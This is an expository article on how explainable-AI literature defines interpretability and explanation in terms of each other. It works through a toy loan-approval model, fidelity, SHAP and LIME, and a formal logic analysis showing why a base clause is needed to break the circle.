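# The circular definition of interpretability and explanation in explainable AI

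## What interpretability, explanation and circular definition mean

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make machine learning systems understandable to people. Researchers in the field have often defined an interpretable model as one that people can explain, and an explanation as an interpretable account of a model. Because each definition depends on the other, they do not determine which models are interpretable or which accounts are explanations.

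In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) collected the field's definitions and found various circular ones, some of which relied on other undefined terms, such as "understanding". *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, still found no consensus on what an explanation is.

Roughly, a model's interpretability is how far a person can understand it, and an explanation is an account of how or why the model behaves as it does. The exact definitions of both are disputed. Explainability is the ability of a model, or of a method applied to it, to produce explanations, though some authors use it to mean interpretability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes differences between explainability and interpretability and then uses the two words interchangeably.

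### Trained models and black boxes

A machine learning model is a function. It takes a description of a case, made up of features such as a person's income, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Developers do not write this function out by hand. They choose a general form with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, and a training procedure searches for the values that give the least error on example cases. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the search as

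$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(z;\theta),\, y)$$

where $z$ is the input, $\theta$ the parameters, $f(z;\theta)$ the model's output, $y$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the measure of error. The trained model is $f$ with the winning values of $\theta$ filled in. Nothing in the formula concerns whether a person could follow the result. One can add a condition, that $f$ be "interpretable" for some target $h$, and the paper does so, but it concedes that the formal content of that word remains an open question.

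The example used throughout is a small bank loan model with three yes/no inputs: *a* (the applicant's income is above a threshold), *b* (the applicant has no past default) and *c* (the applicant has a guarantor). The model approves the loan when (*a* and *b*) or *c* holds. The inputs allow eight kinds of applicant, and the model approves five of them.

| *a*: income above threshold | *b*: no past default | *c*: guarantor | Decision |
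|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Most models that worry people are black boxes, meaning that their workings are hidden from their users or too complex for them to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats these as two separate cases. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated for any human to understand. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. The loan model would also be a black box to applicants if the bank never published its rule, even though the employee who wrote the rule could recite it from memory.

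Models at the other end are simple enough to read. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the kinds that the literature usually accepts as readable: decision trees, if-then rules and linear models, which add up weighted features. Commercial lenders use such models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and gives interpretability as a reason.

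A model from one of these families is not always readable. Lipton considers a stricter test, which he calls simulatability, that requires a person to be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. The loan rule passes easily, but a decision tree with thousands of branches fails. Lipton points out that a compact neural network might be more transparent than such a tree.

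### Explanations produced afterwards

When a model is too complex to read, researchers can either replace it with a simpler one or keep it and explain it after training. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the results intrinsic and post hoc interpretability. Rudin argues for replacing complex models wherever the stakes are high. She reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as the secret COMPAS score.

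Many post hoc methods build a proxy model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one so that people can study it instead. Authors often call the proxy model the "explanation". Mittelstadt finds this confusing, since in philosophy an explanation is normally a set of statements about what caused something. He prefers to treat the proxy model as a tool for deriving such statements.

A proxy model is only useful if it resembles the original, and fidelity measures how closely it does. Guidotti and colleagues compute fidelity like accuracy, but compare the proxy's outputs with the black box's outputs instead of the correct answers. Suppose the proxy for the loan model is "approve whenever there is a guarantor". It matches the model's decision in seven of the eight rows, a fidelity of 87.5%, and fails only for the applicant with a good income, no past default and no guarantor. That figure assumes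 that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If 40 of every 100 applicants belonged to the row where the proxy fails, its fidelity would drop to 60%.

Some methods ask for fidelity only in the neighbourhood of one case. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, sets out the formula behind LIME, a popular method of this kind:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

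Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate proxy from a family $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ defines the neighbourhood of the case $x$, $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ there, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The chosen proxy is the one that best balances matching the black box with staying simple. In the loan example, suppose $x$ is the applicant with a good income, no past default and no guarantor, and the neighbourhood is everyone without a guarantor. The rule "approve when *a* and *b* hold" then matches the model in all four rows of the neighbourhood, but in only five of the eight rows in the whole table.

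A proxy can mislead even when its outputs closely match the model's. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a proxy that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. The resulting explanation would be that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, although the model never uses race. A proxy for the loan model can mislead in the same way. If every applicant with a guarantor happened to be under 25, and no other applicant was, the proxy "approve when *a* and *b* hold or the applicant is under 25" would always agree with the bank's model but would use a feature that the model never receives. Perhaps for this reason, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms that the model used to reach its prediction. This is harder to check than agreement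 in outputs, and the literature uses "fidelity" for both.

In philosophy, the thing to be explained is called the explanandum, and the account that explains it is the explanans. Palacio and colleagues reserve "explanation" for the process that leads from one to the other, but most authors are less strict. Mittelstadt notes that the explanandum in XAI may be the general logic of a model or one of its outputs. "How does the bank decide?" and "Why did the bank approve this woman?" are different questions about the same table. Even the narrower question can have more than one answer. If the woman has a good income, no past default and a guarantor, then "she has a guarantor" is enough to account for the approval, and so is "she has a good income and no past default". Both are true, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

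The reason an explanation makes a model clear usually lies in the audience, the person or group who is supposed to understand the model or the explanation. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call the audience the cornerstone of the field, because whether an account makes anything clear depends on who receives it. Guidotti and colleagues add that the time available also matters, since somebody facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a bank employee processing a loan can study a longer one. A model can also be opaque in different ways to different people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes between a developer who cannot follow the computation, a scientist who does not know the scientific idea behind it, and an ordinary user who has no common-sense grasp of it.

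### What a definition has to do

People define words for many purposes. Hitchcock's book on definition mentions a parent who tells a child what an unfamiliar word means and a labour survey author who must decide which people without a job to label "unemployed". The parent only needs to explain enough for the child to start using the word. The survey author needs a definition that classifies people, including awkward cases, and that other researchers can apply with the same result.

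The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds of definition. A dictionary definition gives a reader enough information to learn how a word is used. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning regardless of what it meant before. An explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, keeps the central uses of an existing word and makes the rest more exact for some purpose. Most definitions of interpretability and explanation in XAI are best read as explications, since both words had ordinary meanings before researchers applied them to neural networks.

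Logicians traditionally place two requirements on stipulative definitions. According to the encyclopedia, much of this also applies to explications.

- **Eliminability.** The definition must allow people to replace the defined word, wherever it occurs, by words they already understand. More exactly, if $L$ is the language before the definition and $L^{+}$ the language with the new word added, then for every sentence of $L^{+}$ there must be a sentence of $L$ that is provably equivalent to it in $L^{+}$.
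- **Conservativeness.** The definition must add no new facts about the world. Any sentence of $L$ that people can prove with the help of the definition must be provable without it. A mere decision about words should not teach anyone something new about the moon.

The loan model can illustrate both. If we define a *solid* applicant as one with an income above the threshold and no past default, we can replace "the bank approves every solid applicant" with "the bank approves every applicant with an income above the threshold and no past default" without changing the meaning. The last two rows of the table confirm that the bank approves these applicants. If the bank adds to the definition that solid applicants repay their loans, the definition violates conservativeness, because anyone could then use it to "prove" that people who meet the two conditions repay, which is a claim about borrowers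 that needs evidence.

The usual way to satisfy eliminability is to keep the defined word out of its own definition. A direct circle breaks this rule in one step, as in "a sofa is a piece of furniture that serves as a sofa". Replacing "sofa" with this definition leaves "sofa" in the sentence, and so does replacing it a second time. The reader learns that sofas are furniture, but not which pieces of furniture are sofas.

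In a two-step circle, each definition looks acceptable until it is read alongside the other. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, a 2009 paper on the structure of dictionaries, contains a toy dictionary in which "bad" means "not good". If "good" in turn means "not bad", then "the soup is bad" becomes "the soup is not good", which becomes "the soup is not not bad", which is equivalent to the original sentence. The two definitions rule out a soup that is both good and bad, but they don't determine which soups are good, and a person who had learned the two words the wrong way round would still satisfy both. Logicians also count such pairs as circular definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* extends the term to any system of definitions that depend on one another. Some circular definitions in mathematics settle every case, but applying these definitions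 of "good" and "bad" requires information from outside the circle.

### Circles in dictionaries and circles in research

Every ordinary dictionary contains circular definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that each word used in a definition is itself defined in the same dictionary. Because the number of words is finite, a reader who keeps looking words up must eventually return to one already seen. *Self reference in word definitions* (Levary, Eckmann and colleagues, 2011) traced these paths through an electronic dictionary of English nouns with 79,689 entries. Nearly all the words in the sample led to the same core of 6,310 entries, which contained many loops. The loops that reflected real connections of meaning were only two to five words long.

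Circular definitions in a dictionary do little harm, because nobody learns a language from a dictionary alone. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), definitions can convey new meanings only to someone who already has enough old ones from another source. A reader who has sat on sofas can understand the word "sofa" even if its definition is poor.

Circular definitions are easier to avoid in a technical glossary than in a general dictionary. *La representación de la variación contextual mediante definiciones terminológicas flexibles* (2016), a Spanish study of technical definitions, draws on earlier work on dictionaries to explain that a general dictionary has to define every word it uses, whereas a technical glossary can leave ordinary words undefined. A circle between two technical terms also does more harm, because researchers use these terms to decide whether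 a method has succeeded. Lipton complained that papers declared their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and that such claims could have a "quasi-scientific character". Palacio and colleagues compare this with research on adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it. For years that field had no clear definition of an attack, and many of the defences researchers proposed soon turned out not to work.

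A definition with a testable target avoids circularity, at least for one kind of explanation. *Position* gives the example of counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest changes to an input that would alter the prediction. For a loan applicant with a good income, a past default and no guarantor, either a clean record or a guarantor would have turned the refusal into an approval, and anyone can check this in the table.

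The circular definitions provide nothing comparable to check. Suppose one team publishes "approve whenever there is a guarantor" as an explanation of the bank's model, and another team denies that it is one. The teams agree on the table, the wording of the rule and the seven rows out of eight. By the definition of explanation, they must find out whether the rule is interpretable. By the definition of interpretability, that depends on whether anyone can explain the rule, so they need to know what counts as an explanation, which is what they disagreed about.

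## How the early definitions came to depend on each other

The two teams in this dispute are stuck because they combined definitions that different authors wrote for different purposes. Most of the wording comes from a few papers from 2017 and 2018.

### The definitions of 2017

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) took interpretability to mean being able "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Many later papers repeated the phrase, which Doshi-Velez and Kim credit to the Merriam-Webster dictionary in a footnote. In the sentence after the definition, they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They mention some candidates, including that an explanation is a kind of logical proof or that it describes a mechanism, but do not choose between them.

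In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. A complex model needs a simpler "explanation model", which they define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". They do not define "interpretable" there, but the surrounding sentences suggest that it means simple and easy to understand.

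Lundberg and Lee then narrow the field to explanation models of one form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $\phi_i$ is the effect credited to that feature, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. The SHAP method chooses the effects by a rule from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

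If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, SHAP starts from the overall approval rate of 15/24 (five in eight). For the applicant with a good income, no past default and no guarantor, it adds 7/24 for the income and 7/24 for the clean record, and subtracts 5/24 for the missing guarantor. The total is 24/24, which matches the bank's decision to approve.

The method guarantees that the effects add up to the model's output, but not that a reader of these four numbers will understand the decision. Under the bank's rule, a good income matters only if the applicant has a clean record and no guarantor, and nobody could work that out from the sum. The formula cannot provide evidence about people, but Lundberg and Lee also ran user studies and report that SHAP values agree with human intuition better than the values from several existing methods.

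*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept, such as the class "boat", into a domain that a person can make sense of. It defines an explanation as the collection of features "of the interpretable domain" that contributed to the decision in a given example. If a network labels a photograph "boat", the explanation might be a heatmap of the pixels that most strongly supported the label.

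Montavon and colleagues give images and texts as examples of interpretable domains, because people can look at them or read them. Their examples of domains that are not interpretable are word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, and undocumented input features. By this standard, "good income and no past default" can explain a loan approval, but "*x1* and *x2*" could not if the bank's file labelled its columns only *x1*, *x2* and *x3* and the key was lost.

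### Substituting one definition into the other

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition fits together with Lundberg and Lee's as follows:

1. A model is interpretable if someone can explain it to a human, or present it to a human in understandable terms.
2. To explain a model is to give an interpretable approximation of it.
3. Putting line 2 into line 1: a model is interpretable if someone can give a human an interpretable approximation of it, or present it in understandable terms.
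4. Putting line 1 into line 3: a model is interpretable if someone can give a human an approximation of it that someone can in turn explain or present in understandable terms, or if someone can present the model itself in that way.

Line 4 still contains "explain", and replacing it with line 2 brings back "interpretable". Ignoring the words about presenting, each round of substitution only adds another approximation. A deep network is interpretable if it has an interpretable approximation, perhaps a large decision tree. The tree is interpretable if it has an interpretable approximation, perhaps a short rule, and so on. The definitions therefore fail the requirement of eliminability, since no number of replacements removes the defined words.

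A similar circularity arises in practice when the output of an explanation method itself needs explaining. In a survey for *Position* with 34 respondents, 44.1% mentioned difficulty understanding the results of such methods or explaining them to end users.

Together, the two definitions also make too many models interpretable. Neither sets a minimum fidelity, so a very poor approximation could count. The rule "approve everyone" is very simple, but it agrees with the loan model in only five rows out of eight. If a readable approximation is enough to make a secret or very complex model interpretable, the word no longer distinguishes models that people can read from black boxes that have been approximated.

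Part of the trouble is that "interpretable" applies to both the original model and its approximation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same family of methods, describes learning a simple approximation "to provide interpretability". Interpretability there results from having the approximation, whereas Lundberg and Lee's definition requires the approximation to be interpretable already. The two statements are compatible if a readable approximation helps people understand an unreadable model, but then "interpretable" needs a separate definition for the approximation.

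The substitution works less well with Montavon and colleagues. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability for machine learning systems, but Montavon and colleagues apply "interpretable" to a domain, such as the set of all images. To complete the circle, a reader would have to stretch Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition to cover domains and ignore Montavon and colleagues' own account of "interpretable". That account refers to what people can look at, read or make sense of, and does not mention explanation.

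### Whether "or to present" breaks the circle

Doshi-Velez and Kim could defend their definition by pointing to the words left out above. If presenting a model in understandable terms is a real alternative to explaining it, some models count as interpretable without anyone having to decide what an explanation is. The bank can print its rule in one plain sentence, so the rule is interpretable. The chain of approximations can then stop at any model that can be presented this way.

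One could also read "to present in understandable terms" as a paraphrase of "to explain". An explanation would then be any presentation in understandable terms, which would break the circle too, because the definition of explanation would no longer contain "interpretable". This reading is harder to reconcile with the paper's next sentence, since Doshi-Velez and Kim would be unlikely to call a definition elusive just after giving one.

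Both readings depend on "understandable terms", which the paper leaves undefined. Guidotti and colleagues noticed that definitions of this kind assume that the concepts in an explanation need no further explanation. That is reasonable for "income" and "guarantor", but a long explanation can consist entirely of familiar terms and still be too hard to follow. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues accept this consequence of their similar definition in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020). They count the Linux source code as interpretable, although they admit that it might overwhelm a developer. They also count very deep decision trees, which fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

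Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition also does not specify what the bank would have to present. A letter that reads "we have refused your application" uses only understandable terms, but it gives the model's output without showing how the model reached it. The definition is not circular by itself, but it relies on an undefined word and does not specify how much of the model an understandable presentation must cover.

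### Whether any single paper contains the whole circle

Palacio and colleagues list definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from twelve sources used in the XAI literature. Seven sources define only explanation, and three define only interpretation. The remaining two, one by Montavon and colleagues and one a 2020 review by Vilone and Longo, define both. These two describe an explanation as features of an interpretable domain, but their definitions of interpretation don't mention explaining. The complete circle appears only when a reader combines definitions from different sources.

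The table leaves out the paper that comes closest to defining the two terms by each other. Guidotti and colleagues define interpretability almost as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, as the ability to explain something to a human or to "provide the meaning in understandable terms". A few lines later, they describe an explanation as an interface between humans and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and "comprehensible to humans". Later in the same section, they say they also call interpretability "comprehensibility". Interpretability therefore includes the ability to supply an accurate proxy that is interpretable to humans, which makes the definition circular.

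Guidotti and colleagues can reply that "comprehensible" has its everyday meaning. The remark about the synonym comes in an entry that describes interpretability as the extent to which humans can understand a model or a prediction, without mentioning explaining. They also list the kinds of model that the literature accepts as interpretable, so a reader can classify a decision tree from the list without using the definitions. The paper in effect has two definitions of interpretability, and only one of them is part of the circle.

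Later authors copied both definitions, sometimes without the surrounding material. *Fairwashing* (2019) gives them in consecutive sentences, crediting Doshi-Velez and Kim for interpretability and Guidotti and colleagues for explanation. It then requires the explanation of a single decision to come from a "human-interpretable domain", and gives the set of linear models as an example. The research can go ahead because researchers already agree to treat linear models as interpretable, and that agreement doesn't depend on the definitions.

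### What dictionaries contributed

Doshi-Velez and Kim cite Merriam-Webster for the meaning of "interpret", as do Guidotti and colleagues, so everyday dictionaries directly influenced the technical definitions. Palacio and colleagues compared entries from six reference works in January 2021. The table below shortens or paraphrases those entries.

| Source | Explanation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
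| Merriam-Webster | making something plain or understandable | explaining something or telling its meaning |
| Cambridge | details or information that make something clear or easy to understand | an explanation or opinion of what something means |
| Oxford | an account or statement that clarifies something | explaining what something means |
| Dictionary.com | a statement that makes something understandable | to explain; to give the meaning of |
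| Princeton | a statement that makes something comprehensible | an explanation of something not immediately obvious |
| Wikipedia | statements that clarify the causes, context and consequences of facts | the assignment of meanings to concepts, symbols or objects |

Palacio and colleagues observe that most of the entries for interpretation rely on the term "explanation", and they conclude that this leads to an "inexorable circular definition". The table shows dependence in only one direction. Five of the six entries for interpretation use "explain" or "explanation", but no entry for explanation uses "interpret" or "interpretation". The entries for explanation instead use words such as "clear" and "understandable". A longer loop may run through those words, as loops do in every dictionary, but the table does not show one.

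The dictionary definitions quoted in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) follow the same pattern. Oxford and Longman both use "explain" to define "interpret", while Cambridge describes deciding what the intended meaning of something is. For "explain", all three dictionaries refer to making something clear, plain or easy to understand, and none refers to interpreting. The Latin origins of the words are similar. According to *A Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues), the verb behind "interpret" could mean to explain, comment or translate, whereas the verb behind "explain" meant to clarify or state clearly.

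The dictionaries are therefore why interpretability was defined through explanation, but the definition of explanation through interpretability came from machine learning. Researchers already called certain families of models interpretable, and they needed a name for a proxy from one of those families. Lundberg and Lee's phrase "interpretable approximation" makes good sense as a description of such a proxy, but it becomes circular when a reader takes the meaning of "interpretable" from a dictionary-based definition.

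### Measuring before defining

Researchers also had practical reasons not to wait for a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning over five years, and they expected European law to require explanations of some automated decisions by 2018. They describe two common ways of claiming success, both based largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a family of models interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in that family.

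Doshi-Velez and Kim think these notions of interpretability seem reasonable because they satisfy the right judges, human beings. But they object that such notions cannot settle comparisons, for example between a model that uses few features and one that uses few typical cases. They propose starting with experiments and deriving working definitions of "explanations, and thus, interpretability" from the results. They distinguish three levels of evaluation.

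- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests real users on a real task. A bank could give loan officers an explanation of the model's decisions and count how many mistaken decisions they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such results compared with how well people do when other people supply the explanations.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simpler tasks, often with members of the public. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
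- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no human subjects. Researchers compute a score, such as the number of conditions in a rule, and use it in place of a measurement on people.

The two levels with human subjects can produce results without a definition of explanation. Suppose participants have to predict the bank's decisions for all eight kinds of applicant. Those who correctly follow "approve whenever there is a guarantor" will get seven right, and those who correctly follow the bank's full rule will get eight. These scores show which text is more useful for prediction, but not which text is an explanation, because participants given only the eight-row table could look up every answer and would also score eight. Asking participants to choose the better explanation lets each of them apply their own standard.

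At the level without human subjects, the two words depend on each other again. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that this level uses "some formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for explanation quality". They had defined interpretability in terms of explaining, and here they judge explanations by a definition of interpretability. If the measure is the number of conditions, with fewer being better, "approve whenever there is a guarantor" scores one and the bank's rule scores three, so the less faithful text is rated as more interpretable. The score is evidence of how well people understand a rule only if earlier work has shown that they understand rules with fewer conditions better.

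Doshi-Velez and Kim give two examples of functionally-grounded experiments. One improves the accuracy of a model "already proven to be interpretable", and the other compares methods on a score such as sparsity. After each example, they note that it assumes someone has already run human experiments to justify the choice of model family or score. If those experiments exist, the procedure is not circular, because the evidence comes from people and the score only extends it to new cases.

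Much of the literature seems to have lacked experiments with people. Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the works they reviewed had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Some used the model's size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, as a rough measure of complexity. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example of an accepted model family is decision trees. They say people have "considered" these "interpretable in many situations", which is a weaker claim than saying that people have tested them. Without human experiments, a researcher who calls a method's explanations interpretable because they are small trees is only repeating the assumption that small trees are interpretable.

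Doshi-Velez and Kim also described how measurements might eventually lead to a definition. They imagined a large grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the grid could then reveal which properties of tasks and methods matter. They warned that filling it in would take substantial resources, since every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. Meanwhile, other authors were already quoting the provisional definition as if it were final.

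### The pattern in later surveys

In the 2019 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticised the field for using interpretability and explainability interchangeably and offered a list of terms to separate them. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, and link explainability to an explanation that is an accurate proxy and comprehensible to humans. For comprehensibility, they draw on an older account by Michalski, which asks for pieces of information "directly interpretable in natural language". The definitions therefore lead from interpretability to explaining, then to comprehensibility, and back to "interpretable". Their account does not depend on this loop, because they go on to treat understandability as the most essential concept and tie it to an audience.

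Zhang and colleagues shortened Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition to "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human". Their version drops the option of presenting a model without explaining it, so interpretability always requires an explanation. They saw that "explanation" was still undefined and tried to define it. In their view, explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or something people can convert into rules, and the terms should come from knowledge of the subject, such as words for a language task or image patches for a vision task.

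This gives the definition some content that anyone can check. The bank's rule has the required form and uses terms familiar to a lender. But Zhang and colleagues also accept accounts that are not rules if they contain key elements "which can be used to construct explanations", a phrase that uses the word it is supposed to clarify. Their example is a heatmap. They say that it is not strictly a complete explanation and needs "further human interpretation", which people usually do automatically when they look at it. So for heatmaps, interpretability depends on explanation, and a complete explanation depends on an act of interpretation that Zhang and colleagues do not define.

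*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) also uses interpretability to define explanation. In this paper, an explanation of a system $f$ is a function $g$ that approximates $f$ and "is considered interpretable by humans according to some criterion". This is close to Lundberg and Lee's definition, but the paper also supplies a criterion. A function is interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, is no greater than a limit $k$. Since this criterion does not mention explanation, the definition is not circular. Evidence from people is still needed to choose $k$ and to show that functions with short programs are the ones people understand.

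## When a circular definition fails and when it works

A limit on program length gives a definition a starting point outside the circle. A small formal model can illustrate what goes wrong when two definitions have no such starting point, though none of the sources quoted so far writes its definitions this way.

### A formal model of the circle

Let $R(y,x)$ mean that $y$ correctly describes $x$, $I(x)$ that $x$ is interpretable, and $E(y,x)$ that $y$ explains $x$. Without Doshi-Velez and Kim's words "or to present", the two definitions become:

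$$I(x) \iff \exists y\; E(y,x)$$

$$E(y,x) \iff R(y,x) \wedge I(y)$$

A thing is interpretable if something explains it, and one thing explains another if it correctly describes it and is itself interpretable. Substituting the second line into the first gives:

$$I(x) \iff \exists y\,\bigl(R(y,x) \wedge I(y)\bigr)$$

The word "explains" no longer appears, but $I$ still appears on both sides. Suppose a bank uses a neural network $N$, an analyst builds a decision tree $t$ that correctly describes $N$, and a colleague writes a sentence $s$ that correctly describes $t$. There are no other descriptions.

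Since nothing describes $s$, it is not interpretable. The only description of $t$ is $s$, so $t$ is not interpretable either, and by the same reasoning neither is $N$. The formula gives a definite but absurd answer, since a plain English sentence fails to be interpretable merely because nobody has written a second sentence about it.

Now suppose that $s$ also describes itself, in line with Lundberg and Lee's view that a simple model represents itself perfectly. The formula then requires that $s$ is interpretable if and only if $s$ is interpretable, which is true either way. It also requires that $t$ is interpretable exactly when $s$ is, and $N$ exactly when $t$ is. The formula therefore allows all three to be interpretable or none of them, and it doesn't determine which is right.

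A network represents itself perfectly, and so does a sentence. If the network, the tree and the sentence all represent themselves, four answers fit the definition, including one in which only the network is interpretable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test for this kind of failure that the logician Padoa published in 1900. A set of statements does not define a word if there are two different ways of applying the word that both satisfy the statements while everything else stays the same. The answers "all three" and "none" are two such ways, because what describes what is the same in both. The facts about descriptions therefore do not determine which things are interpretable, and the pair of definitions fails the requirement of eliminability.

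The pair of definitions does meet the other traditional requirement, conservativeness. No matter which descriptions apply to which models, the formula is always satisfied if nothing is interpretable, because its right-hand side is then false for everything. The definitions are therefore compatible with any facts about models and add no new ones. For the same reason, they can never establish that a particular model is interpretable, however many descriptions of it researchers produce.

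### Adding a base clause

Mathematicians often define a word partly in terms of itself. The encyclopedia's example is raising a number to a power:

$$m^{0} = 1, \qquad m^{n+1} = m^{n} \cdot m$$

To find $2^3$, a reader applies the second equation three times to get $2^0 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2$, then uses the first equation to replace $2^0$ with 1, which gives 8. Definitions of this kind are called recursive, and the first equation is the base clause, the part that settles some cases without using the word being defined. Without the base clause, every power of every number could be 0, since $0 = 0 \cdot m$ satisfies the second equation.

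The XAI pair resembles the second equation on its own. To add a base clause, let $B(x)$ mean that the audience understands $x$ without an explanation:

$$I(x) \iff B(x) \vee \exists y\,\bigl(R(y,x) \wedge I(y)\bigr)$$

If the audience understands $s$ in this way, then $s$ is interpretable. Then $t$ is also interpretable, because $s$ describes it, and so is $N$, because $t$ describes it. This holds whether or not $s$ describes itself.

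A definition with a base clause can still leave some cases open. If another network and another tree describe each other, and nothing else describes either of them, the formula allows both to be interpretable or neither. Mathematicians add a rule that nothing meets a definition unless its clauses require it to, which excludes both the network and the tree. Without a base clause, the same rule would exclude everything.

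The words "or to present in understandable terms" could have served as a base clause if Doshi-Velez and Kim had specified which terms are understandable. Other researchers have proposed base clauses, such as limits on a model's size or the results of tests on people.

Some circular definitions work without a base clause. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a word $G$ can apply only to the numbers 0 and 1. It applies to 0 if it applies to at least one of the two numbers, and to 1 if it applies to neither. $G$ must apply to at least one number, because if it applied to neither, it would apply to 1. But it cannot apply to 1, because 1 qualifies only if $G$ applies to neither number. So $G$ applies only to 0, and the definition is equivalent to "$x = 0$" and meets both traditional requirements. It works because the "neither" condition rules out the possibility that $G$ applies to nothing.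 The XAI pair has no negation to do this, so it needs a base clause before anything can qualify.

### The cost of longer chains

The formal model treats a description as either correct or not, but real proxy models match only some of the outputs. Suppose a fidelity of 90% is enough to count as correct. Out of 100 applicants, $s$ and $t$ disagree about 10, and $t$ and $N$ disagree about 10. Wherever $s$ and $N$ disagree, there must be a disagreement in at least one of those two comparisons. If $d$ is the share of cases on which two things disagree, then:

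$$d(s,N) \le d(s,t) + d(t,N) = 10\% + 10\% = 20\%$$

The sentence may therefore agree with the network on as few as 80% of cases. With five steps of 90% agreement each, that minimum falls to 50%. The network would still count as interpretable under the recursive definition, because every step meets the standard.

These figures are the worst case, since errors can cancel. For example, the description "approve anyone with a good income or a guarantor" matches the original loan rule in seven of the table's eight rows. A second description, "approve whenever there is a guarantor", matches the first description in six rows. Together, these matches guarantee only that the second description agrees with the original rule in at least five rows, but it actually agrees in seven, because it corrects a mistake in the first description.

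Only a direct comparison between the last description and the original model can reveal this. A bank could insist on one, and count a model as interpretable only if the audience already understands it or something they already understand describes it directly:

$$I(x) \iff B(x) \vee \exists y\,\bigl(R(y,x) \wedge B(y)\bigr)$$

This definition is not circular, since $I$ appears only on the left. It also depends heavily on $B$. Once researchers can say what an audience understands without an explanation, they have little need for the recursive part.

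### Starting from a guess

Programmers sometimes use circular definitions deliberately. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, an online forum post, uses clustering, or sorting data points into groups, as an example. A point belongs to the group whose typical values it fits best, and a group's typical values are the averages of its points. An algorithm can start with a guess and apply the two definitions in turn.

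For example, suppose the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the first guess is that the two groups have averages of 1 and 2. The first group then gets only the point 1, and the second gets the rest, with an average of 7. Since 2 is closer to 1 than to 7, it moves to the first group. The averages become 1.5 and 9.5, and no more points move. The distances between the points corrected the poor first guess.

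The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed this kind of procedure into revision theory, a general account of circular definitions. They developed it mainly to explain truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), they take the meaning of "true" to come from definitions such as "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Such a definition becomes circular when the sentence it covers mentions truth. For example, "this sentence is true" can be true or false without contradiction, just as the self-describing sentence $s$ can be interpretable or not.

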